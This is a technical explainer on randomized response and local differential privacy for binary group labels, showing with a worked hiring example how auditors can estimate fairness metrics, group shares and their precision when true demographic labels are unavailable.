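# Randomized response for binary attributes and its use in measuring fairness

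## Why measuring fairness needs group labels, and why they are hard to get

Randomized response is a method for asking people a sensitive yes-or-no question without learning any one person's true answer for certain. Each person answers through a chance device, such as a coin or a few lines of code, that sometimes reverses the true answer. Someone who has thousands of these answers and knows how often the device reverses them can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes. Researchers who study the fairness of automated decisions have adopted the method because their work depends on knowing who belongs to which group, which is sensitive information they often cannot get.

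Suppose an organization screens 10,000 applicants with a classifier, a program that accepts or rejects each one. One applicant in ten belongs to a minority group, and the classifier accepts 30% of the minority and 50% of everyone else. An auditor looking for this gap has the decision for each applicant but not their group, and so can calculate only the overall acceptance rate, 48% (4,800 out of 10,000). Knowing the minority's share of the pool helps little, because the overall rate could be 48% whether the classifier accepted none of the minority or all of them. The minority's acceptance rate could be anywhere from 53 percentage points below everyone else's to 58 points above it.

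A is a person's true group label, 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else. Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, 1 for acceptance. Y is the outcome, which in this example is 1 if the applicant is qualified. The counts for the example are below.

| | Minority (A = 1) | Rest (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Accepted | 300 | 4,500 |
| Qualified | 400 | 4,500 |
| Qualified and accepted | 240 | 3,600 |
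| Unqualified and accepted | 60 | 900 |

### The metrics

The simplest metric is the difference between the two acceptance rates. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, call it statistical disparity:

SD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

The minus sign means that the minority loses out. Many auditing studies take the absolute value, which discards this information. Ajarra and Basu (2026) keep the sign in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, reasoning that an audit should identify which group the model favors.

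Dividing the rates instead of subtracting them gives a ratio, 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against workplace discrimination. Under its guidelines on employee selection, it generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The ratio in the example is well below this threshold of 0.80. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

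The guidelines may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. Separately, New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors of automated hiring tools to compute the ratio for every demographic group, as Bogen (2024) explains in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*. The law lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of 10,000 people could omit a group of 199.

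A gap in acceptance rates may have an explanation that the auditor considers legitimate. Conditional statistical disparity compares only people who share some other feature, X:

CSD = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, A = 0)

Suppose that 400 of the minority applicants and 6,000 of the others have relevant experience, and that the classifier accepts 180 and 3,600 of them. The acceptance rates are 0.45 and 0.60, a gap of −0.15. Among applicants without experience, it accepts 120 of 600 and 900 of 3,000, which gives rates of 0.20 and 0.30 and a gap of −0.10. Both gaps are smaller than the overall −0.20 because a smaller share of minority applicants have experience. An auditor can't use a formula to decide whether to set aside the part of the gap due to this difference, because that is a question about hiring.

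The next metrics bring in the outcome. Equal opportunity difference looks only at qualified people and asks how often each group gets in:

EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = 240/400 − 3,600/4,500 = −0.20

This gap equals the statistical disparity only because of the particular counts in this example. Equalized odds is stricter because it requires the groups to have equal acceptance rates among the qualified and also among the unqualified. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) must not depend on a for y = 1 or y = 0. In the example, the classifier accepts 10% of unqualified minority applicants and 20% of other unqualified applicants, a second gap of −0.10. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) measures a violation by the largest absolute value of these gaps, which is 0.20 here.

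Predictive parity turns the question around. It starts from the people whom the classifier accepted and asks how many of them are qualified:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = 240/300 − 3,600/4,500 = 0

Mozannar and colleagues state the same condition in terms of false discovery rates, the share of accepted people who are unqualified. Here the rate is 20% in both groups, so the classifier passes this test despite failing every other one in this list. Its owner could truthfully advertise that result, so an audit has to state which metric it used.

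The metrics also require different data. An auditor can compute statistical disparity from decisions and group labels alone. To compute equal opportunity, the auditor must also know which rejected applicants were qualified, and the organization that rejected them may never find out. But every metric conditions on the group label A, so the auditor cannot compute any of them without it.

### Why the labels are missing

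The law sometimes forbids asking people which group they belong to. According to guidance from the FDIC, the US insurer of bank deposits, lenders may not ask credit applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless a law requires the information, with a few other exceptions such as testing their own compliance. Mortgage lenders and employers, by contrast, must give applicants the chance to report such information, Bogen notes. France rejects racial categories on principle, which all but rules out racial statistics.

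Mozannar and colleagues wrote that credit card companies in 2020 could not ask about race, yet had to prove that their decisions did not discriminate. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, in force since July 21, 2026, has loosened the second requirement. It removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results, whatever the lender intended. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the details. The bureau maintains that the credit statute never permitted such a test. Brad Lipton, a former senior official there, said in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* that the change invites big banks and tech firms to discriminate by race.

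The federal government may also stop collecting demographic data on workers. Since 1966, US companies with at least 100 employees have filed yearly counts of their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the requirement. The agency argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and burdensome to collect. US federal policy is therefore reducing both the supply of group labels and the duty to use them. Other lawmakers are moving in the opposite direction, and Ajarra and Basu cite New York City's audit law and the European Union's recent digital legislation as examples.

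Organizations have reasons to avoid collecting group labels. Villeneuve, Park and McCullough observe in *Eyes Off My Data* that a company that discovers bias in its system and has no plan to fix it may face legal consequences for knowing about it. The people asked for their labels have better reasons to withhold them. Governments and companies have used records of race, religion and disability against the people in them, and a label given for a fairness audit could later be used for advertising or surveillance.

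Bogen finds that response rates to voluntary questions tend to be low, and that some communities refuse or misreport more than others. Uneven refusal is a bigger problem than a small sample because it biases the estimate. Suppose that 60% of accepted minority applicants answer the group question but only 40% of rejected ones do. The auditor then sees 180 acceptances among 460 minority respondents, a rate of 39% instead of the true 30%. If accepted and rejected applicants outside the minority group answer at the same rate, the measured gap is −0.11 instead of −0.20, and the auditor can't detect the error from the data.

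Auditors who lack group labels commonly guess them. US lenders and health insurers estimate race from surname and address with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It gives each person a probability for each category, and analysts either use these probabilities directly or assign the most likely category. The method is less accurate for minority groups. Bogen cites some research in which imperfect guesses made disparities look too small and other research in which they made disparities look too large. Visual observation can be worse. One healthcare study found error rates of up to 66% when it compared observed labels with what patients reported about themselves. In all these cases, the auditor does not know the error rate for the population being audited. Randomized response also produces many wrong labels, but the designer of the procedure chooses how often they are wrong.

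### Why deleting the attribute does not help

A classifier can still discriminate without group labels, because other features carry much of the same information. A feature that correlates strongly with group membership is called a proxy. The standard American example is the zip code, which tracks race closely because of past housing discrimination. An organization may nevertheless believe that its classifier is fair because it has no group labels to use. This idea is usually called "fairness through unawareness", and Villeneuve and colleagues object that it merely hides the discriminatory effect.

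A classifier can reproduce the whole gap in the running example using only applicants' addresses. Suppose 75% of the minority and 25% of everyone else live in the north of a city, and the classifier uses only the district, accepting 20% of applicants from the north and 60% from the south. The minority's acceptance rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30, and the rate for everyone else is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50. The disparity is −0.20 even though the classifier never used a group label. The choice of X in the conditional metric needs to be justified because the two groups have identical acceptance rates within each district, so an auditor who conditioned on district would report no disparity.

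Removing the proxies as well would not guarantee fairness under every metric. Mozannar and colleagues note that a model using only features independent of group membership can still violate a condition such as equalized odds, which also depends on the outcome.

Proxies have a legitimate use in auditing. Bogen distinguishes inference, which uses a zip code to guess a person's race, from comparing zip codes with one another. Such a comparison can show that a model disfavors applicants from majority-Black areas, but not how it treats Black applicants as a group, since many live elsewhere.

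### Adding noise to the totals or to each answer

Differential privacy is a family of techniques that add random noise to data or results so that the output reveals little about any one person. The noise can be added at two points, and the choice between them determines whom people have to trust.

In the central model, applicants give their true labels to a collector, who computes the totals and adds noise before releasing them. The noise can be small. If the collector shifts each minority count in the example by five, reporting 305 acceptances among 995 people, the auditor computes a rate of 30.7% instead of 30.0%. But the collector still holds 10,000 true labels, which a thief could steal, a court could order released, or a new owner could use for other purposes.

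Randomized response follows the local model, in which each person's label is randomized before it is sent to the collector, often on the person's own phone. The collector receives only the reported group label Z, which equals the true label A or its opposite. If the device keeps the true answer with probability 0.75, about 2,500 of the 10,000 labels in the collector's file are wrong, and neither the collector nor anyone who steals the file can tell which. The labels are therefore less accurate than in the central model, and the auditor has to recover some of the lost accuracy by calculation.

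The local model addresses the fear of misuse more directly than it does the other obstacles. People can still refuse to take part, and a lender legally barred from asking about race may also be barred from asking through a randomizer. Mozannar and colleagues propose the method for cases like this one but do not examine its legal feasibility.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Makhlouf and Arcolezi note that some published studies of privacy and fairness find that local noise makes decisions fairer, while others find that it makes them less fair. Comparing two such results requires checking what the researchers compared, because studies can use randomized labels in three different ways.

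In the running example, the measured gap shrinks from −0.20 to about −0.04 when an auditor uses reported labels instead of true ones, even though the classifier's decisions are the same. The change is entirely measurement error, because on average 2,250 of the 3,000 people who report minority membership are majority members whose answers the device flipped. Mozannar and colleagues warn that an auditor who treats reported labels as true will underestimate discrimination, even when the classifier does not use the reported label.

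A developer may instead train two classifiers, one on true labels and one on reported labels. Makhlouf and Arcolezi do this with the same algorithm and settings, then test both classifiers on people whose true labels they know. They use true labels for the test because a deployed model is likely to be used on true data, whatever it was trained on. Any difference they find is a real difference in whom the classifiers accept. Training on reported labels may improve the results or worsen them, and the size of the change depends on the data, how the algorithm learns and the amount of noise.

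The remaining comparison involves no classifier. A researcher measures the disparity in a dataset of past outcomes, randomizes the group column and measures again. In the example, 40% of the minority and 50% of the rest are qualified, a gap of −0.10 in Y. Randomizing the labels shrinks the measured gap to about −0.02, by the same arithmetic as in the audit of a single classifier, with outcomes in place of predictions. The noisier dataset is no fairer, because nobody's outcome has changed, and there is no reason to expect a classifier trained on it to show a gap of −0.02 between the true groups.

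## How randomized response works for a yes-or-no attribute

Randomized response began as an interviewing technique for reducing the bias that refusals and false answers cause in surveys. Interviewers usually tried to win the respondent's confidence. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, instead proposed changing what they asked for, reasoning that people would cooperate more readily if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer.

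### Warner's spinner

Each respondent spins a pointer where the interviewer cannot see it. The pointer stops on the group of interest with probability p and on "everyone else" with probability 1 − p. The respondent says "yes" if it stopped on their own group and "no" otherwise, but never says where it stopped. *The Randomized Response Technique* (Hochberg, Stutts and Reinfurt, 1976) describes the same design as a choice between two statements, "I belong to the group" and "I do not belong to the group". The interviewer learns whether the chosen statement is true of the respondent but not which statement it was.

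Suppose the applicants in the running example use a spinner with p = 0.75, and the auditor records "yes" as Z = 1 and "no" as Z = 0. If the pointer lands on "I belong to the group", minority applicants say yes and everyone else says no, so Z equals the true label A. If it lands on "I do not belong to the group", minority applicants say no and everyone else says yes, so Z is the opposite of A. Everyone answers truthfully, but the effect is the same as flipping each person's true label with probability 1 − p = 0.25.

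A table of the probability of each report, given the true label, describes the design completely:

| | Reports 1 ("yes") | Reports 0 ("no") |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (A = 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Rest (A = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Warner pointed out that the spinner could instead be labeled "true" and "false", and the respondent would make a true or false statement about their group to match. The table is the same, but he thought this version would feel quite different to respondents, and he left open which version would get more cooperation. An app can make the choice for people by drawing a random number that determines whether it reverses their label.

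The retention probability p sets how much each answer reveals. At p = 1 the method is ordinary direct questioning. At p = 0.5 both rows of the table are identical, so the answers carry no information about the group. Values below 0.5 add nothing new, because the auditor can swap "yes" and "no", which makes p = 0.2 equivalent to p = 0.8.

### Coins, beads and unrelated questions

Statisticians have developed many other designs since 1965, and survey researchers have used them to ask about doping, corruption and lies on CVs. But when Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) reviewed the standard designs in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, they found surprisingly few applications.

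Textbooks on differential privacy usually present a version with two coin flips. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A minority applicant therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, and anyone else does so with probability 0.25, the same as with the spinner. The retention probability is 0.75 rather than 0.5 because the random answer is also correct half the time.

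In a forced-response design, chance alone sometimes determines the answer. Hochberg and colleagues describe a version by Morton that uses a box of colored beads. A respondent who draws a red bead answers the sensitive question. A respondent who draws a white or blue bead instead responds to the statement "The color of this bead is white", so a white bead forces a "yes" and a blue bead forces a "no". If half the beads are red, a quarter are white, and a quarter are blue, the table again matches the spinner's.

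The unrelated-question design goes back to a suggestion by Simmons, and Greenberg and colleagues worked out its theory in 1969. Chance selects either the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether the respondent was born in North Carolina. Simmons thought that people would answer more truthfully if one of the two questions was entirely innocuous. Let ρ be the probability of getting the sensitive question and μ the share of people whose true answer to the harmless one is yes. Then:

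P(Z = 1 | A = 1) = ρ + (1 − ρ)μ

P(Z = 1 | A = 0) = (1 − ρ)μ

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, note that the answer to the harmless question must be independent of the answer to the sensitive one. In an audit of ethnic groups, asking whether respondents were born in North Carolina could easily violate this condition, since a group with many immigrants would have fewer members born there. Asking about month of birth is safer, and using a coin flip is safer still. With a coin flip and ρ = μ = 1/2, the design becomes the two-coin version.

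A surveyor who does not know μ needs a second sample. Greenberg and colleagues used the device with both samples, with a different ρ in each, and solved the two resulting equations. Moors later showed that surveyors get a more precise result by asking the second sample only the harmless question, directly, and using that estimate of μ in the first sample's equation.

Each row of the table below gives the four entries of the 2×2 table for one of these designs. The unrelated question here is whether the respondent was born in the first three months of the year, with μ taken as 0.25. The design in the last row has a serious flaw.

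| Design | A = 1 reports 1 | A = 1 reports 0 | A = 0 reports 1 | A = 0 reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner, p = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Two fair coins | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Beads: 50% red, 25% white, 25% blue | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated question, ρ = 0.5, μ = 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Coin that can force only "yes" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

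*Lambda-randomization* (2026) distinguishes respondents who randomize their own answers from a data holder who randomizes a file after collecting it. The probabilities in the table can be the same in both cases, but only the first follows the local model.

### When chance can force only a "yes"

Many popular explanations of randomized response use a single coin. Respondents answer truthfully if it lands heads and say "yes" if it lands tails. Imai's *Sensitive Questions* (2015) gives a survey model of this kind, in which the probability of a "yes" is π/2 + 1/2. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a survey about doping that used the birthday of the respondent's mother instead of a coin. Respondents whose mothers were born between January and April had to say "yes" whatever the truth.

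Only a "yes" is ambiguous in such a survey. Members of the group say "yes" whether they answer truthfully or the coin forces them to, so anyone who says "no" is not a member. If the 10,000 applicants used the single coin, all 1,000 minority applicants would report 1, along with about 4,500 of the others. The remaining 4,500 or so would report 0, and the collector would know for certain that each of them belongs to the majority.

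A device that can force only a "yes" may be acceptable when only one answer is embarrassing. Abowd and Schmutte give the example of a question about cheating on taxes, where honest taxpayers are probably happy for others to know that they don't cheat. But people may want to keep either answer about group membership private, and the group at risk can vary by place and time. A device that could force only a "no" would be worse for the minority, since every "yes" would identify a member.

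If an answer reveals a person's true attribute with certainty, no finite value of the privacy parameter ε is possible either. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), which applies randomized response to the marking of AI-generated text, defines the method with both probabilities of a "yes" strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the single-coin version. The two-coin version avoids the problem but requires one more flip. In the running example, it also gives a slightly more precise estimate of the group share.

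### Estimating the group share

The auditor sees only the reports, but can work backward from the number of people who say "yes". Let π be the group share, the true proportion with A = 1, and λ the reported share, the proportion with Z = 1 that the design produces on average. A "yes" comes either from a member whose answer the device kept or from a non-member whose answer it flipped:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

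In the running example, λ = 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. The formula is easier to interpret in a different order:

λ = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π

Flips alone would produce 25% "yes" answers if the pool contained no minority applicants at all. Each percentage point of minority applicants then adds half a point. To estimate π, the auditor takes the observed share of "yes" answers, written λ̂, subtracts the 25% and doubles what is left. The general formula is:

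π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If exactly 3,000 applicants report 1, the estimate is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.10, which is correct. The count will usually differ a little from 3,000. With 3,080 reports of 1, the estimate is 0.116, so an error of 0.8 percentage points in the reported share becomes an error of 1.6 percentage points in the estimate.

These errors average out to zero over repeated surveys. The expected value of λ̂ is λ, and putting λ into the formula for π̂ gives

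E(π̂) = ((1 − p) + (2p − 1)π − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = π

so the estimator is unbiased, provided that people follow the device's instructions. The calculation also requires the exact value of p, which the auditor knows.

The same reasoning works for any of the tables above. Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016), in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, treat every yes-or-no design as a 2×2 matrix and derive one estimator for all of them. Write t₁ for the probability that a member says "yes" and t₀ for the probability that a non-member does:

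π̂ = (λ̂ − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

For the birth-month design, t₁ = 0.625 and t₀ = 0.125. The expected reported share is 0.175, so the estimate is again (0.175 − 0.125) / 0.5 = 0.10. The estimator fails only when t₁ and t₀ are equal, because members and non-members then give the same mix of answers. *Lambda-randomization* shows that with more than two groups, the analyst does the equivalent calculation by inverting a larger matrix.

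### The cost in precision

Suppose the n respondents are a random sample from a large population. Each report is then a yes-or-no draw with probability λ, so the variance of λ̂ is λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing λ̂ by 2p − 1 divides its variance by (2p − 1)²:

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

Substituting the formula for λ and multiplying out gives λ(1 − λ) = (2p − 1)²π(1 − π) + p(1 − p). The variance therefore splits into two parts, as Warner showed:

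Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The term π(1 − π)/n is the sampling variance a survey would have even if everyone answered directly and truthfully. The other term is the variance added by the device. In the running example, the sampling variance is 0.000009 and the device adds 0.000075, more than eight times as much. The standard error, the square root of the total, is about 0.0092, compared with 0.0030 for direct truthful answers. A 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 10% would run from about 8.2% to 11.8%, rather than from 9.4% to 10.6% with direct truthful answers.

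The loss grows quickly as p approaches 0.5. The next table keeps the 10,000 applicants and the 10% minority and changes only the retention probability. The last column shows how many direct truthful answers would give the same precision.

| Retention probability p | Reported share λ | Standard error of π̂ | Equivalent direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0030 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.0048 | about 3,900 |
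| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.0092 | about 1,070 |
| 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.0247 | about 150 |
| 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.0498 | about 36 |

Warner calculated that for a group that makes up half the population, a survey with p = 0.75 needs about 400 people to reach a standard error of 0.05, while direct questioning needs about 100. Randomized response therefore needs four times as many people here, compared with more than nine times as many for the minority of 10%. The device adds the same variance whatever the size of the group, but sampling variance is smaller for a small group, which makes the relative increase larger. Fairness audits often concern small groups, so they tend to need the larger increase in sample size.

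An auditor may care only about these 10,000 applicants, not a wider population. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* likewise assumes a fixed pool of respondents. Direct truthful answers would then give the minority share exactly, with no standard error. Randomized answers would still have the variance added by the device, so the standard error would fall only from 0.0092 to 0.0087.

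A surveyor can reduce the variance that the device adds by collecting more information from each person. Hochberg and colleagues describe a flask, suggested by Chow, that holds nine red beads and six white ones. When the respondent turns it over, five beads line up in the neck, and the respondent reports how many are the color assigned to their group. This adds only a seventh as much variance as a single bead would, but some answers reveal much more about the respondent's group. If red is assigned to the minority, a minority member is 21 times as likely as anyone else to report five beads, compared with a ratio of 1.5 for a single bead.

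### When the noise is worth it

Truthful direct answers are the wrong benchmark if people will not give them. Suppose 10% of applicants belong to a minority, a fifth of those minority applicants would deny their membership when asked directly, and nobody else would lie. Direct questioning would then give an estimate of around 8%, with a standard error of only 0.0027, so the confidence interval would usually miss the true value.

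Statisticians compare a biased method with a noisy one by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the running example, randomized response with p = 0.75 has a lower error than direct questioning when more than about 9% of minority applicants would deny their membership. Warner made the same comparison for a minority of 40% whose members conceal their status 10% of the time. With 1,000 respondents, randomizing gave 3.41 times the mean squared error of direct questioning at p = 0.6, but 0.21 times at p = 0.9. Larger samples favor randomization because they reduce variance and leave bias unchanged.

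His comparison assumes that the device gets everybody to cooperate. Lowering p makes that more plausible but the estimate less precise, so the best value depends on how respondents behave, which cannot be determined from the formulas.

### Comparing the designs

Hochberg and colleagues report that when Greenberg and colleagues compared six designs, Warner's was far less efficient than the others. This result can mislead because the comparison varied the probability of getting the sensitive question, and the same probability produces different rates of wrong labels in different designs. At a probability of 0.75, Warner's spinner flips a quarter of all answers. An unrelated question with μ = 1/2 gives a wrong label only an eighth of the time, because half of the harmless answers match the truth by chance. Its standard error in the running example is 0.0053 instead of 0.0092, but each report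 reveals more about the person who gave it.

Two designs with the same 2×2 table have the same variance, because the table is the only part of a design that enters the formula. *A Simple Algorithm for Estimating Distribution Parameters from n-Dimensional Randomized Binary Responses* (2018) compares Warner's spinner with an independent-question device and finds that their error factors are equal when both provide the same level of privacy. The choice between a spinner, a coin and a box of beads therefore depends on what respondents will understand and accept. Boruch argued that people would more readily accept a plain instruction to lie or tell the truth than the more complicated procedures.

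### Estimates below zero

The estimator π̂ can be negative, which is impossible for a share. With p = 0.75, this happens whenever fewer than 25% of respondents say "yes", which can occur if the device flips fewer majority answers than expected. If 22 of 100 applicants report 1, the estimated minority share is (0.22 − 0.25) / 0.50 = −0.06. If the true share is 10%, about 11% of samples of this size will give a negative estimate. With 10,000 applicants, this practically never happens, because zero is almost 11 standard errors below the true share.

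Warner mentioned in a footnote that the estimated share can be negative, and called this possibility remote in large samples. That is true for a share of 10% but not for a group that is nearly or entirely absent. Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues point out in *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (2026) that the chance of a negative estimate for such a group stays close to one half however many people take part. An auditor examining many small branches or job categories can expect to see negative estimates regularly.

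Pinzón and colleagues compare three ways to correct negative estimated shares. An analyst can set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest, choose the valid set of shares closest to the original estimate, or choose the valid set that makes the observed reports most likely. With several groups, these methods give different results, and the third was never the least accurate in their experiments. With two groups, all three replace a negative estimate with 0 and an estimate above 1 with 1.

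A clipped estimate still needs a margin of error. The sample with 22 "yes" answers is consistent with any minority share from zero to about 10%, so reporting only "0%" would wrongly suggest that the sample contains no minority applicants.

Clipping also introduces bias. When the true share is zero, the unclipped estimates fall on both sides of zero and average to zero. Clipping raises the negative ones to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, so the average becomes positive. For samples of 100 people with p = 0.75, it is about 3.5%. Pinzón and colleagues explain that no method that always returns a valid share can avoid this bias.

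The bias matters most when an auditor combines many small estimates. Suppose a company has 50 branches with 100 applicants each, and none of the applicants belongs to the minority. The average of the 50 unclipped estimates will be close to zero, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the auditor clips each branch's estimate before averaging, the average will be about 3.5%, and adding more branches will not reduce it. The auditor should keep the negative values, combine the branches, and clip only the final figure.

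## What the privacy parameter guarantees

The retention probability p fully describes a spinner or a pair of coins, but not a device that treats the two groups differently, such as the birth-month question. Differential privacy describes all of these devices with one privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), which limits how much more likely a member of one group can be to give any particular report than a member of the other.

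### The definition

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, give the standard definition. A report Z satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every possible report z and any two true labels a and a′,

P(Z = z | A = a) ≤ e^ε × P(Z = z | A = a′)

The condition applies to each person's report separately, before a collector sees it. At ε = 0, both groups must report 1 equally often, as they do with Warner's spinner at p = 0.5. Larger values of ε let the groups' reports differ more, which makes the reports more useful and less private.

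For a yes-or-no report, only two ratios matter. As before, t₁ and t₀ are the probabilities that a member and a non-member say "yes", with t₁ the larger. A "yes" is t₁/t₀ times as likely from a member as from a non-member, and a "no" is (1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁) times as likely from a non-member as from a member. Neither ratio may exceed e^ε. The smallest ε that a design satisfies is therefore the one given in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*:

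ε = max{ ln(t₁/t₀), ln((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)) }

In Warner's design t₁ = p and t₀ = 1 − p, so both ratios equal p/(1 − p). Setting this equal to e^ε and solving for p gives

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With p = 0.75, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. When estimating the group share, the auditor divides by 2p − 1, which equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| ε | Largest ratio e^ε | Retention probability p | 2p − 1 | Expected wrong labels among 10,000 |
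|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.622 | 0.245 | 3,775 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 2,689 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 1,192 |
| 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 110 |

The last row uses the value that LinkedIn chose for its fairness measurements. Published values vary far more than those in the table, and Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, cite a range from 0.01 to 10. A binary device would keep the true label 50.25% of the time at 0.01 and flip about one label in 22,000 at 10. Two systems that both offer "local differential privacy" can therefore protect people to very different degrees.

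For the birth-month design, with t₁ = 0.625 and t₀ = 0.125, the ratio is 5 for a "yes" and 2.33 for a "no". ε is the logarithm of the larger ratio, so it is ln 5, or about 1.61. People who say "no" get better protection than this ε guarantees.

The single coin that can force only a "yes" has t₁ = 1 and t₀ = 0.5. The ratio for a "yes" is 2, which alone would give an ε of 0.69, lower than the spinner's. But for a "no", the definition requires 0.5 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every finite ε. Adding a small chance of a forced "no" makes ε finite but still large. A device that asks for the truth half the time, forces "yes" 49% of the time and forces "no" 1% of the time has an ε of ln 51, or about 3.9.

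### What an observer learns from one report

An observer usually has some idea of a person's group before seeing the report. Bayes' rule shows how the report should change it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of membership divided by the probability of non-membership:

P(A = 1 | Z = z) / P(A = 0 | Z = z) = [P(A = 1) / P(A = 0)] × [P(Z = z | A = 1) / P(Z = z | A = 0)]

Under ε-local differential privacy, seeing a person's report multiplies the odds that they have the attribute by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε.

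In the running example, someone who knows only that 10% of applicants belong to the minority starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a given applicant does. A reported 1 triples those odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, while a reported 0 divides them by three, to 1 to 27, or 3.6%. The expected counts give the same percentages, since 750 of the 3,000 people who report 1 belong to the minority, as do 250 of the 7,000 who report 0. The difference between 25% and 3.6% also determines how much the noise shrinks a measured gap.

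| ε | Probability of membership after a reported 1 | After a reported 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| ln 3 | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 1.5% |
| 4.5 | 90.9% | 0.1% |

If 10% of applicants belong to the minority, the observer's best guess about any applicant is "majority", whichever value the applicant reports, until e^ε exceeds 9, at ε = 2.2 and p = 0.9. Above this value of ε, the better guess for anyone who reports 1 is "minority". At ε = 4.5, that guess would be right for about ten out of eleven people who report 1.

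How much a report changes an observer's belief depends on what the observer believed before. At ε = ln 3, an observer who thinks someone is 90% likely to be a member goes to 96% after a reported 1 and to 75% after a reported 0. The largest change a single report can cause at this ε is about 27 percentage points, from 37% to 63% or the reverse. At ε = 4.5, it is 81 points.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, express the guarantee as a limit on accuracy instead of belief. Suppose an observer uses the reports to flag people as minority members. Let F be the probability of flagging a majority member and M the probability of missing a minority member. Whatever rule the observer follows,

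F + e^ε × M ≥ 1 and e^ε × F + M ≥ 1

With ε = ln 3, flagging everyone who reports 1 would on average flag 25% of the majority and miss 25% of the minority (F = M = 0.25). An observer who flags no more than 5% of the majority must miss at least 85% of the minority. Among the 10,000 applicants, this observer would on average flag at most 150 minority members and 450 majority members.

These limits do not depend on the observer's computing power or skill. Abowd and Schmutte note that differential privacy also lets the collector publish the procedure and its parameters, keeping only the random draws secret, and that further processing of the reports cannot weaken the guarantee. A calculation that uses only Z has no additional access to A, so an auditor can compute any number of metrics from one set of reports, or train a model on them, without increasing the ε for the group label.

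### Why the symmetric design is the best one

Kairouz and colleagues proved that, for a binary attribute, no method with the same ε gives the collector more information than symmetric randomized response. A programmer can exactly reproduce any ε-private method, with any number of possible outputs, by running symmetric randomized response with p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and then processing the result, possibly with more random draws, without looking at the true label again.

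The birth-month question, for example, has ε = ln 5, and the symmetric device with the same ε keeps the true label with probability 5/6. Suppose a program runs this device and then changes each 1 to 0 with probability 1/4. A minority member then reports 1 with probability 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.625, and anyone else does so with probability 1/6 × 3/4 = 0.125, the same probabilities as in the birth-month design. The extra step only discards information, so the birth-month question gives a less precise estimate. For the 10,000 applicants, the standard error of the estimated minority share is 0.0076 with the birth-month question and 0.0063 with the symmetric device.

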